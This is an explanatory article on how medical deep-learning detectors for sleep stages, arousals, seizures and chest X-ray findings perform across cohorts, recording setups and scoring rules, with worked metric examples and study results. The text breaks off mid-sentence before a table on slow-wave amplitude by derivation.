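# Testing medical deep-learning detectors across cohorts, scoring centres and recording setups

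## Detectors, recordings, cohorts and kinds of test

A medical detector is a computer model that marks when an event or state occurs in a patient's recording, or indicates whether a finding is present in an image. Developers have built detectors for epileptic seizures, sleep stages, brief disturbances that interrupt sleep, and signs of disease on X-rays. Detectors are attractive mostly because they save labour. *Dreem Open Datasets* (Guillot, Sauvet and colleagues, 2019) reports that a sleep technologist takes half an hour to an hour to score one night's recording by hand. Hospitals now record some patients' brain activity for three days at a stretch.

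Older detectors computed quantities that an engineer had chosen, such as the power in a frequency band, and a classifier learned to sort them. Deep-learning detectors learn both what to compute and how to classify it from labelled examples. These examples come from a cohort, a set of patients or volunteers whom one study or clinic recruited, recorded and labelled under its own procedures. The detector learns whatever regularities the cohort contains, including some that come from one hospital's amplifiers, patients or staff rather than from sleep or epilepsy. A detector that relies on these will do worse elsewhere, which researchers check by testing it across cohorts.

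### From the electrode to the file

For an overnight sleep study, a technician fixes electrodes to the scalp, beside the eyes and under the chin, and adds sensors for heartbeat, airflow, breathing effort and blood oxygen. The combined recording is called a polysomnogram (PSG). Sleep staging relies mainly on three of its signals: the electroencephalogram (EEG) from the brain, the electrooculogram (EOG) from the eyes and the electromyogram (EMG) from the chin muscle (Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues, 2025, *SLEEPYLAND*).

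Voltage is always measured between two points, so each EEG channel is a difference in voltage between electrodes, called a derivation. C4-M1, a standard derivation, is the voltage over the right-hand centre of the scalp minus the voltage at the bone behind the left ear. Older files write A1 for the reference at the ear. The full set of derivations in a recording is its montage.

These differences are only tens of millionths of a volt, so an amplifier enlarges them, and filters in the equipment remove slow drift and some of the high frequencies. A converter then measures the signal at fixed intervals. The equipment in the Sleep Heart Health Study, a large American cohort, took 125 EEG measurements a second. At that rate, thirty seconds of one derivation is a row of 3,750 numbers, and an eight-hour night is 3.6 million. A sampled signal can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling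 rate.

Sleep researchers usually exchange these rows of numbers in the European Data Format (EDF), whose header gives each channel's label, sampling rate, unit and range. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The National Sleep Research Resource*, describe several problems with this exchange. Many laboratories save recordings in their equipment supplier's own format and have to export them. Some headers lack units or misstate them, and a file of labels can fall out of sync with its signal, but a detector will still produce an answer from such files.

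### What the scorer sees

The labels come from a scorer, a trained person who reads through the night's recording. To label sleep stages, the scorer divides the recording into about a thousand scoring epochs of 30 seconds and gives each epoch one label. Most laboratories now follow the manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), which defines five stages: wake, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, and the non-REM stages N1, N2 and N3. The resulting chart of sleep stages across the night is called a hypnogram.

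In relaxed wakefulness with closed eyes, most people's EEG has a regular rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles a second (Hz) at the back of the head. In N1 that rhythm gives way to weaker, slower, mixed activity. N2 has sleep spindles, which are bursts at 11 to 15 Hz that typically last between half a second and two seconds (Purcell, Manoach and colleagues, 2017, *Characterizing sleep spindles in 11,630 individuals from the National Sleep Research Resource*). N3 has large slow waves. In REM sleep the EEG looks much like N1, but the eyes dart about and the chin muscle goes slack.

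An arousal is a brief shift towards wakefulness, much shorter than a scoring epoch. *A Review of Methods for Sleep Arousal Detection Using Polysomnographic Signals* (Qian, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the AASM criterion, which requires at least ten seconds of sleep followed by an abrupt change in EEG frequency lasting at least three seconds. The change must be into the theta or alpha bands (roughly 4 to 13 Hz) or above 16 Hz, and spindles don't count. Heart rate and breathing effort often rise too. In REM sleep, scorers also look for a jump in the chin EMG.

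Seizures are mostly recorded with ordinary EEG, which uses electrodes over the whole scalp. A typical seizure appears as a rhythmic discharge that stands out from the background, then changes in frequency and size and often spreads to neighbouring electrodes. Shah, von Weltin and colleagues (2018), in *The Temple University Hospital Seizure Detection Corpus*, point out that seizures build gradually and often have no discrete start or stop. Their annotators therefore labelled each seizure channel by channel, and the team added a summary label that runs from the earliest onset on any channel to the latest end.

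A detector takes the same set of signals from every recording and produces the same kind of label. The sleep-staging network in *Inter-database validation of a deep learning approach for automatic sleep scoring* (Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman, 2021) takes two EEG derivations, one EOG and the chin EMG, all converted to 100 measurements a second. Each 30-second epoch therefore enters as a grid of 4 by 3,000 numbers. The network outputs a probability for each of the five sleep stages, and the most probable stage becomes the label. Detectors of arousals or seizures more often give a probability for every short stretch of signal. A threshold turns each probability into a yes or no, and neighbouring yeses merge into one event. Researchers have several rules for deciding whether that event matches one marked by the scorer.

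### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a night has 1,000 scoring epochs and the scorer found an arousal in 100 of them. A detector flags 120 epochs, and 80 of those are among the scorer's 100. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Scorer: arousal | Scorer: no arousal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: arousal | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Detector: no arousal | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

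Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of the scorer's arousals that the detector found: 80 / 100 = 0.80. Precision is the share of the detector's flags that the scorer agrees with: 80 / 120 = 0.67. A detector can buy either one at the expense of the other, by flagging almost everything or almost nothing, so researchers often report their harmonic mean, the F1 score:

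F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 0.73

Plain accuracy, the share of epochs on which detector and scorer agree, is (80 + 860) / 1,000 = 0.94. This high score means little, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.90 on the same night.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with p_e, the agreement two scorers would reach by chance if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Here both would score "arousal" by chance in 0.12 × 0.10 of epochs and "no arousal" in 0.88 × 0.90, so p_e = 0.804.

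kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.69

A detector that never flags anything has a kappa of zero. Studies of agreement between human scorers usually report kappa too, so it is useful for comparing a detector with people.

With five sleep stages, researchers compute F1 for each stage against the other four, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the five scores. Dei Rossi and colleagues tested a combination of several staging models on 25 healthy volunteers and got an F1 of 94.2% for REM sleep, 57.2% for N1, and a macro F1 of 83.6%. N1 took up about 7% of those volunteers' nights but has a fifth of the weight in macro F1. Guillot and colleagues weight each stage by how common it is, which tends to give a higher figure for the same labels.

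### Internal and external tests

These numbers depend on which patients the tester used. An internal test uses unseen patients from a cohort that also supplied training data. Researchers usually split one cohort at random, train on perhaps 80% of it and test on the rest. An external test uses a cohort that supplied no training data.

The random split guards against a model that has memorised its training examples, provided each person's recordings stay together. Many sleep cohorts hold two nights from the same person, and if one night is used for training and the other for testing, the model is tested on a patient it has already seen. Dei Rossi and colleagues, working with a cohort of families, also kept all members of a family on the same side of the split.

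Such care cannot reveal whether a detector depends on the cohort. A detector might learn to label an epoch N3 when the slow waves exceed a certain height, even though that height is right only for one laboratory's amplifier settings. If the held-out patients slept in the same laboratory, the shortcut works on them too. Similarly, if a scorer marks arousals generously in both the training and test labels, a detector that copies this habit looks accurate. A random split estimates the error on further patients from the same source. Adding patients makes the estimate more precise, but it still applies only to that source.

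Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman compared internal and external performance on six public sleep databases. They trained a separate network on 80% of each database, tested it on the remaining 20%, and then ran it on the other five databases in full. For their best design, the average kappa was 0.80 in the internal tests and 0.54 in the external ones. The network trained on patients at a hospital in The Hague scored 0.79 in its internal test and between 0.41 and 0.69 on the other databases. Its worst result was on recordings of 20 healthy subjects from Belgium. The network trained on those recordings reached 0.83 in its own internal test, so they were not especially hard to score.

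A larger training set does not seem to solve the problem. The Sleep Heart Health Study has 8,444 recordings, far more than any of the training sets in that experiment. Dei Rossi and colleagues trained an EEG-only model on this cohort alone and compared it with the same design trained on all of their American cohorts. The two models performed similarly only on the Sleep Heart Health Study itself. On other cohorts, the single-cohort model performed much worse, in some cases by a very large margin.

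### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is the general term for a difference in distribution between training data and test data. If x is a stretch of signal and y is its correct label, then p(x) describes which signals occur and how often, p(y) describes how common each label is, and p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the signal. A random split keeps all three the same in the training and test data, apart from chance differences, but testing on a new cohort can change any of them.

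Using a different amplifier changes p(x). The equipment in the Sleep Heart Health Study removed frequencies below 0.15 Hz, while recordings from the Danish Centre for Sleep Medicine keep only the band from 0.3 to 70 Hz. The same night of sleep would produce a different trace on each, with the slowest components weaker in the Danish one. A scorer would probably give both traces the same labels, but a detector might label them differently.

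A cohort with fewer events has a different p(y), which changes a detector's scores even if it recognises events equally well. If the cohort has 55 arousals per 1,000 epochs instead of 100, the detector from the table above still finds 80% of them, which is now 44, and still raises a false alarm in 4.4% of the quiet epochs, which is now 42. Precision drops from 0.67 to 0.51 and F1 from 0.73 to 0.62, while accuracy rises slightly from 0.940 to 0.947. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman prefer kappa partly because it is robust when classes differ in frequency. It does better than accuracy here, but still falls from 0.69 to 0.60.

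When cohorts use different rules to score the same event, p(y|x) changes between them. A hypopnoea is a partial reduction in breathing during sleep. Zhang and colleagues report that the AASM has changed its criteria several times in about 15 years, and at one point published a "recommended" and an "alternative" definition side by side. The definitions differ over how far blood oxygen must fall and whether an arousal can count instead. The same dip in airflow can therefore be scored as a hypopnoea in one cohort but not in another. Cleaning up the signal does not help with this, because the difference is in the scoring rule.

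In practice, the three tend to change together. When arousals are rarer, the mix of signals also changes, and an ambiguous stretch of signal is less likely to be an arousal. A new scoring rule can change the correct label even for an unambiguous signal.

### The public cohorts

Studies in this field reuse a handful of public cohorts, several of which come from the National Sleep Research Resource (NSRR). This online repository opened in April 2014 with support from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, and by November 2023 it held 27 datasets covering 46,214 people. Researchers register, sign a data use agreement and download the recordings as EDF files along with the scorers' labels. Most refused requests are ones that the participants' consent does not cover, such as a company asking for data closed to commercial use. NSRR staff also document how each study made its recordings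 and produce versions with common channel names and sampling rates. Without the repository, anyone testing a detector on several cohorts would have to negotiate a separate agreement and decode a separate file layout for each.

The table draws mainly on the descriptions by Dei Rossi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Guillot and colleagues and Shah and colleagues. R&K stands for the older rules of Rechtschaffen and Kales.

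| Cohort | People | Recordings | EEG | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep Heart Health Study (SHHS) | Adults of 40 and over, most with disordered breathing in sleep | 8,444, at home | C4-A1, C3-A2; 125 Hz | R&K, converted to AASM |
| Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) | Black, white, Hispanic and Chinese-American adults aged 54–95 | 2,056, at home | C4-M1, Fz-Cz, Cz-Oz; 256 Hz | AASM |
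| Outcomes of Sleep Disorders in Older Men (MrOS) | Men of 65 and over | 3,933, at home | C4-A1, C3-A2; 256 Hz | AASM |
| Dreem, healthy (DOD-H) | Volunteers aged 18–65, France | 25 | 12 derivations; 250 Hz | AASM, five scorers |
| Dreem, apnoea (DOD-O) | Patients with suspected sleep apnoea, California | 55 | 8 derivations; 250 Hz | AASM, five scorers |
| Sleep-EDF | 78 healthy adults; 22 with mild trouble falling asleep | 197 | Fpz-Cz, Pz-Oz; 100 Hz | R&K, converted to AASM |
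| Temple University seizure corpus, version 1.2.0 | 315 hospital patients | 822 sessions | 19 channels | Start, end and type of seizure |

SHHS was set up to study whether disordered breathing in sleep leads to heart disease, and its sample reflects that aim. Several of the older studies from which it recruited had deliberately over-sampled snorers, according to the European Genome-phenome Archive's *Sleep Heart Health Study (SHHS-BioLINCC)* entry. SHHS enrolled 6,441 people between 1995 and 1998, and 3,295 of them had a second recording a few years later, according to the National Sleep Research Resource's *Sleep Heart Health Study* page. The shared data leave out participants from the Strong Heart Study, which follows American Indian communities, for reasons of sovereignty. Researchers still use these old recordings. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, from January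 2026, draws on SHHS, MrOS and MESA.

Cohorts with different names can share staff and scoring procedures. The first data in the NSRR came from sleep reading centres under Susan Redline, a sleep researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Redline also helped write the manual for MESA's central reading centre, *MESA Sleep Polysomnography Scoring Manual* (Arnold, Boucher and colleagues, 2013), which refers to procedures that SHHS had put in place early on. Moving from SHHS to MESA for a test changes the participants, the decade, the montage and the written rules, but it probably changes scoring habits less than moving to an unrelated laboratory would.

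The Dreem sets are small, but each night has labels from five technologists at three sleep centres, which almost no other public cohort offers. Published descriptions of the recordings conflict, so it is worth checking the files themselves. For the healthy volunteers, Guillot and colleagues give a sampling rate of 250 Hz, while Dei Rossi and colleagues give 512 Hz. The channel lists also appear to be swapped between the two papers, since the eight derivations that one assigns to the apnoea patients are the eight that the other assigns to the volunteers. Descriptions of MESA differ in a smaller way. Dei Rossi and colleagues write Cz-Oz, but the National Sleep Research Resource's *polysomnography introduction* has Oz-Cz, which reverses the subtraction and so turns the trace upside down.

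Sleep-EDF combines recordings from two different groups. The larger part comes from healthy people aged 25 to 101. The smaller part, 44 nights, comes from a 1994 drug study in which 22 people each slept one night after taking the sedative temazepam and another after taking a placebo.

The Temple corpus comes from the archive of a working hospital, including intensive care units, epilepsy monitoring and outpatient visits. Trained undergraduates labelled it, and Shah and colleagues report high agreement with neurologists on the portion they checked. Because seizures are so rare in the archive, the team selected sessions likely to contain them by searching the neurologists' reports for phrases that suggested seizures and by running two existing seizure detectors. As a result, seizures fill about 7% of the corpus, compared with an estimated 0.2% of the archive. A detector's precision should therefore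 be far lower on unselected hospital EEG than on the corpus. The selection may also favour seizures that the two detectors could already find, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

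## Why accuracy changes on a new cohort

A detector's accuracy would change from one cohort to another even if every laboratory used the same amplifier, electrode positions and scoring manual. The network may have learned to recognise the hospital as well as the disease, and the new patients may be harder or easier to score than the old ones. The rate of events usually changes too, which changes precision.

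### Learning the hospital along with the disease

If most of the sick patients in a training set come from one hospital, a network can predict sickness well in that set from traces of the hospital in the recordings. Machine-learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut, and using it raises the network's score on an internal test.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early and clear demonstration using chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120 images, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care 3,807. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount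 Sinai images and one on both, and kept back a fifth of the patients for testing. They used the Indiana images only for external testing.

They evaluated the networks by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

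| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did worse at the other hospital than at its own, while the drops at Indiana were small enough to be due to chance. Oddly, the network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC on the pooled images (0.931) than on either the NIH part (0.733) or the Mount Sinai part (0.805).

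The AUC on a test set pooled from two hospitals can exceed the AUC at either one, because most of the image pairs it compares are between hospitals. In the pooled test set used by Zech and colleagues, roughly 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore correctly orders about 74% of the pairs made up of one image with pneumonia and one without. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. Ranking by hospital alone should then give an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this on the test set and got 0.861.

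A network can only use the rule if it can recognise the hospital. A separate network did this correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right was one clue. Removing it would probably not have helped much, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

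A model may recognise a hospital without relying on it to detect pneumonia, so the team also varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
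|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on the internal test. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the Indiana score gradually fell. The internal gains are far too large to be due to chance. The drop at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for its best and worst results overlap.

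The study could not identify every difference between the hospitals. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the images also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The gap in pneumonia rates, 34.2% versus 1.2%, therefore reflects differences in labelling as well as in illness.

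Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

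Some shortcuts come from treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Such a network does best on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. An external test might miss this, since hospitals everywhere use drains.

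Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, in MedCLIP, a model that learned from both X-rays and medical text. Their drain labels are unreliable, though, because software supplied the labels for patients without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected.

### Shortcuts in newer models

Many developers now train a small classifier on the outputs of a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from a big collection of mostly unlabelled data. One might hope that a large and varied collection would remove the traces of individual hospitals from those features.

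In pathology, where the images are scanned tissue slides, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that models' outputs clustered more strongly by medical centre than by tissue or cancer type. According to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), researchers could predict the centre with 93–99% accuracy from the outputs of nine of the study's ten models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later comparison of 20 models, in which none was fully robust to centre differences, although those with more training data tended to do better.

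In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) ran a modern version of the skewed-rate experiment on six pathology foundation models, using four sets of cancer slides, each from two centres. They varied the link between centre and diagnosis across five levels, from no link to a perfect one. The test slides had no such link, so relying on the centre could only lower a model's accuracy.

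Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, although two of the models lost little accuracy on one of the breast cancer sets. The team also tried ComBat, a statistical correction that estimates and removes each centre's typical offset and spread. It lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 configurations, possibly because it also removes some information about the disease.

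EEG recordings also carry traces of the cohort they came from. In *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations*, Zare (2026) could distinguish a Greek dementia cohort from a Korean one almost perfectly using the outputs of any of five EEG foundation models. Zare cautions that this is not purely an effect of recording site, because the cohorts also differ in other ways.

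*CRCC* (Wong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the problem, because its seven sites used the same type of EEG recorder. The task was to distinguish people with major depression from healthy controls. Two sites had recorded only controls, one had recorded only patients, and two had 286 patients and five controls between them. Only the remaining two had a reasonable mix, and the team used each in turn as an external test.

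The best existing methods averaged a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.80 in internal tests and 0.53 at the external sites, where guessing gives 0.50. The internal figure is weak evidence that the methods detect depression, because a model could score well by recognising the site. With one of the mixed sites held out, the other six had 379 controls and 388 patients. A rule that called everyone at the two control-only sites healthy and everyone else depressed would classify 334 of the controls and all of the patients correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Using identical recorders does not solve this problem if the sites recruit different groups.

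Clinicians also often disagree on whether a patient has depression. Wong and colleagues cite a kappa of only 0.28 for agreement between clinicians on the diagnosis. This limits how well any method can do, but it does not readily explain such a large gap between internal and external results.

A model can even use a person's identity as a shortcut. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) examined three foundation models on four small EEG datasets and found that their outputs strongly reflected whose recording it was. Training the models further on each task made this stronger in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

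One of the datasets, on chronic stress, has 17 people. An earlier study reported a balanced accuracy of up to 0.90 on it, with recordings from the same people in both the training and test data. When Lin and colleagues kept each person's recordings in only one of the two sets, they got between 0.43 and 0.50. Separating people is therefore essential, but they argue it is not sufficient. In a small cohort, some stable trait of the participants' EEG may correlate with the label by chance, and a model can use that trait to classify unseen members of the same cohort.

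Hospitals might try to catch such errors with a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tried them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi.

A plausible heatmap is poor evidence that a particular answer is right. On a set of findings at Stanford, the better network's heatmap peaked in the right place 57.5% of the time, while radiologists located the findings correctly 88.8% of the time. The team then measured how concentrated each heatmap was on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence. This did not meaningfully improve the detector at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse for one network.

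### Patients who differ

Even a detector that doesn't rely on shortcuts can be applied to patients unlike those it was trained on. They may differ in age, for example, and sleep changes greatly over a lifetime. Baumert, Hartmann and Phan (2023), in *Automatic sleep staging for the young and the old*, assembled recordings from 1,232 children aged 4 to 10, 3,757 adults up to age 74 and 2,788 people aged 75 and over. Deep (N3) sleep made up 32% of the children's sleep, 14% of the adults' and 13% of the oldest group's.

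Researchers trained the same network design separately on each of three age groups and once on all three together. The network used one EEG derivation and one EOG channel, and they tested each version on recordings left out of its training.

| Training data | Accuracy on children | Accuracy on people of 75 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Same age group | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| Adults only | 78.9% | 88.1% |
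| All ages | 87.5% | 88.1% |

The model trained on adults lost ten percentage points of accuracy on children. It recognised only 21.7% of their N1 epochs, compared with 66.6% for the model trained on children. It also overestimated the share of REM sleep, typically by about a third. Adding children's data to the training set recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

Age may not be the whole explanation. All but 18 of the children came from a single cohort, a trial of surgery to remove the tonsils and adenoids, and none of the adults did, so moving from adults to children also meant changing cohort. The two adult groups came largely from the same cohorts, and the model transferred between them with almost no loss in performance. The results could reflect a large effect of childhood and a small effect of old age, or a smaller effect of childhood combined with a cohort effect.

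Overall accuracy also hides large errors on individuals. Even models trained on the right age group sometimes misestimated a clinical measure, such as the share of the night spent in one sleep stage, by more than 100%. Baumert and colleagues therefore want developers to report results for each recording as well as for the whole cohort.

Disease can affect accuracy as much as age does. In Parkinson's disease, the waking EEG often slows, sleep spindles weaken or vanish, and the eye movements of REM sleep can become rare or unusual. Many people who later develop Parkinson's first have REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which the muscles do not fully relax during REM sleep and people act out their dreams. Low muscle tone, one of the usual signs of REM sleep, is therefore unreliable in these patients.

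Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues (2026), in *Fully-automated sleep staging*, measured the effect on U-Sleep, a sleep-staging network. Their version was trained on 19,236 recordings of people without such diseases. It averaged a kappa of 0.81 on other recordings from the same sources, but only 0.66 on two research cohorts of patients and controls. Further training on these two cohorts raised that average to 0.74.

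The team then ran the retrained network on recordings from a Danish sleep clinic that had supplied no training data. Patients and controls came from the same clinic, which makes the comparison between them useful. The median kappa was 0.75 for the controls, 0.65 for patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder alone, and 0.59 to 0.64 for those with Parkinson's disease. But the controls were younger and had fewer breathing disturbances, so disease may not account for the full difference.

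Some of these recordings are hard for people to score too. A second scorer relabelled 31 nights from the research cohorts, mostly nights on which the network and the first scorer had disagreed. The two scorers reached an average kappa of 0.54 with each other, while the network reached 0.59 with the first scorer and 0.58 with the second. A low score on such recordings partly reflects uncertainty about the correct labels.

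### Event rate and precision

Precision falls when events become rarer, as in the earlier example with 55 arousals instead of 100. We can calculate the size of this drop for any detector. Let π be the event rate, the share of seconds that contain an event. Let Se be the sensitivity (recall) and Sp the specificity, the share of event-free seconds that the detector leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is 1 − Sp.

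In a recording of N seconds, πN seconds contain an event, and the detector flags Se × πN of them. The remaining (1 − π)N seconds are event-free, and it wrongly flags (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = Se × π / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π))

The ratio of correct to false flags is simpler still:

correct flags / false flags = [Se / (1 − Sp)] × [π / (1 − π)]

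The first bracket describes the detector at its chosen threshold, and the second depends only on the cohort. If the odds of an event halve, the number of correct flags per false flag also halves.

In *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers*, Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues (2026) trained an arousal detector on MESA and tested it second by second on 205 other MESA recordings and on 50 recordings from Iceland. In the MESA test, arousals filled 5.8% of the seconds, and the detector had a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.65.

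In MESA, about 582 of every 10,000 seconds belonged to an arousal. The detector found 425 of them and falsely flagged 229 of the other 9,418 seconds, a false-positive rate of 2.4%. In the Icelandic cohort, only 341 of every 10,000 seconds belonged to an arousal. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the detector would find 249 of these and falsely flag 235 other seconds, giving a precision of 249 / 484 = 0.51. The observed precision was 0.50.

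| | MESA | Iceland, if only the event rate changed | Iceland, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds in an arousal | 5.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Recall | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| False-positive rate | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Precision | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The close match in precision is partly luck, because recall and the false-positive rate both rose and their effects nearly cancelled. Still, the change in event rate can account for the fall in precision, F1 and kappa to within about a hundredth. A lower score on a new cohort does not necessarily mean that the detector has become less able to detect events.

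The event rate depends on the labels as well as the patients. The Icelandic participants were younger than those in MESA, with a median age of 42.5 against 68, and had fewer arousals per hour. But each MESA recording was labelled by one scorer, while each second of an Icelandic recording counted as arousal only if at least five of ten scorers had marked it. If Pitkänen and colleagues had required seven scorers, there would have been fewer arousal seconds, and precision could only have stayed the same or fallen.

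The same arithmetic can make a detector look better on a new cohort. When Zech and colleagues tested their NIH-trained network on Mount Sinai data, its AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695, but its precision rose from 1.5% to 40% because pneumonia was far more common there. They had set the threshold on each test set to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases, so recall was the same.

A detector normally keeps its threshold when it is used on a new cohort, and its recall may then change a great deal. Chapagai and colleagues found that one network's recall for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, dropped from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford. The network still ranked the images well, with an AUC above 0.82, but almost none of the Stanford oedema cases scored above the threshold chosen at NIH. A change in event rate alone could not have caused this drop. To tell a shift in scores from a change in event rate, a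 reader needs the recall, the false-positive rate and the event rate for each cohort.

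## Electrode placement, reference electrodes and missing channels

A detector's scores can also shift because the new cohort's equipment recorded voltages between different electrodes. Suppose that at one instant the potential is 30 microvolts (µV) at C4, 5 µV at the M1 electrode behind the left ear, and 28 µV at Cz, on top of the head. The derivation C4-M1 is then 30 − 5 = 25 µV, while C4-Cz is 30 − 28 = 2 µV. C4 and Cz sit close together and pick up much the same activity, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it. A detector trained on C4-M1 would receive a nearly flat trace from C4-Cz, even though the patient's brain activity was the same.

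### Computing one derivation from others

A laboratory can undo its choice of reference if the file holds the right channels. Suppose it recorded both C4 and M1 against Cz. The file then contains C4-Cz = 2 and M1-Cz = 5 − 28 = −23, and subtracting one from the other gives the missing derivation:

C4-M1 = (C4-Cz) − (M1-Cz) = 2 − (−23) = 25

Subtracting one EEG channel from another cancels out Cz if both were recorded against it. This is called re-referencing, and some researchers plan for it when they record. *Anticipation of Stress and Relaxation Dynamically Impacts Sleep* (2025) recorded every EEG electrode against Cz, including the two behind the ears, then re-referenced the channels to the electrode behind the opposite ear for sleep staging.

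A recording's channels can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each electrode and a line for each recorded derivation. If a route of lines connects two electrodes, the voltage between them can be computed by adding or subtracting the derivations along the route. Otherwise it cannot be computed, because nobody measured the voltage between the two groups of electrodes. The table applies this rule to the EEG channels of four public cohorts, using the channel lists that Grieger, Raskob and colleagues compiled for a sleep-staging network described below (*AnySleep*, 2026).

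| Cohort | Recorded EEG derivations | Also computable | Not computable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHHS | C4-A1, C3-A2 | None | C4-C3, C4-A2 |
| MESA | Fz-Cz, Cz-Oz, C4-M1 | Fz-Oz | C4-Cz, Fz-M1 |
| Sleep-EDF | Fpz-Cz, Pz-Oz | None | Cz-Oz, C4-M1 |
| DOD-O | C4-M1, C3-M2, F3-F4, F3-M2, F4-O2, F3-O1, O1-M2, O2-M1 | All other pairs of these eight electrodes | Anything with Cz |

Seven well-chosen derivations are enough to connect DOD-O's eight electrodes, so the dataset has one more than it needs. F3-O1 should equal F3-M2 minus O1-M2 at every instant, so users can check this equality to look for swapped or inverted channels.

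Re-referencing works only if the channels share the same units, filters and timing, and if neither signal exceeded the amplifier's range. A loose reference electrode also adds noise to every derivation that uses it. Two Montreal cohorts on the same list measured each scalp electrode against both ears linked together. C4 minus C3 is easy to compute from their files, but C4-M1 is not, unless the file also has a channel for one ear alone.

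### Why deep sleep depends on the derivation

To identify deep (N3) sleep, scorers look for slow waves of more than 75 µV from trough to peak. This threshold dates from the older rules, under which everyone measured slow waves at C4-M1. Since 2007 the AASM manual has also accepted F4-M1, Fz-Cz and Fpz-E1 (E1 is an electrode beside the eye), but it has kept the same threshold.

Kemp, van Someren and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of Human Sleep Depth Is Being De-Standardized*, measured what difference this makes. They recorded eight electrodes against Pz, at the back of the head, in patients with various sleep disorders, and built six derivations of the same slow waves by subtraction. They then compared the average height of the waves over five-minute periods of N3 in 29 patients. The last column below gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation between patients divided by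 the mean) after removing the effects of anything, such as age, that made a patient's waves larger or smaller on all six derivations.

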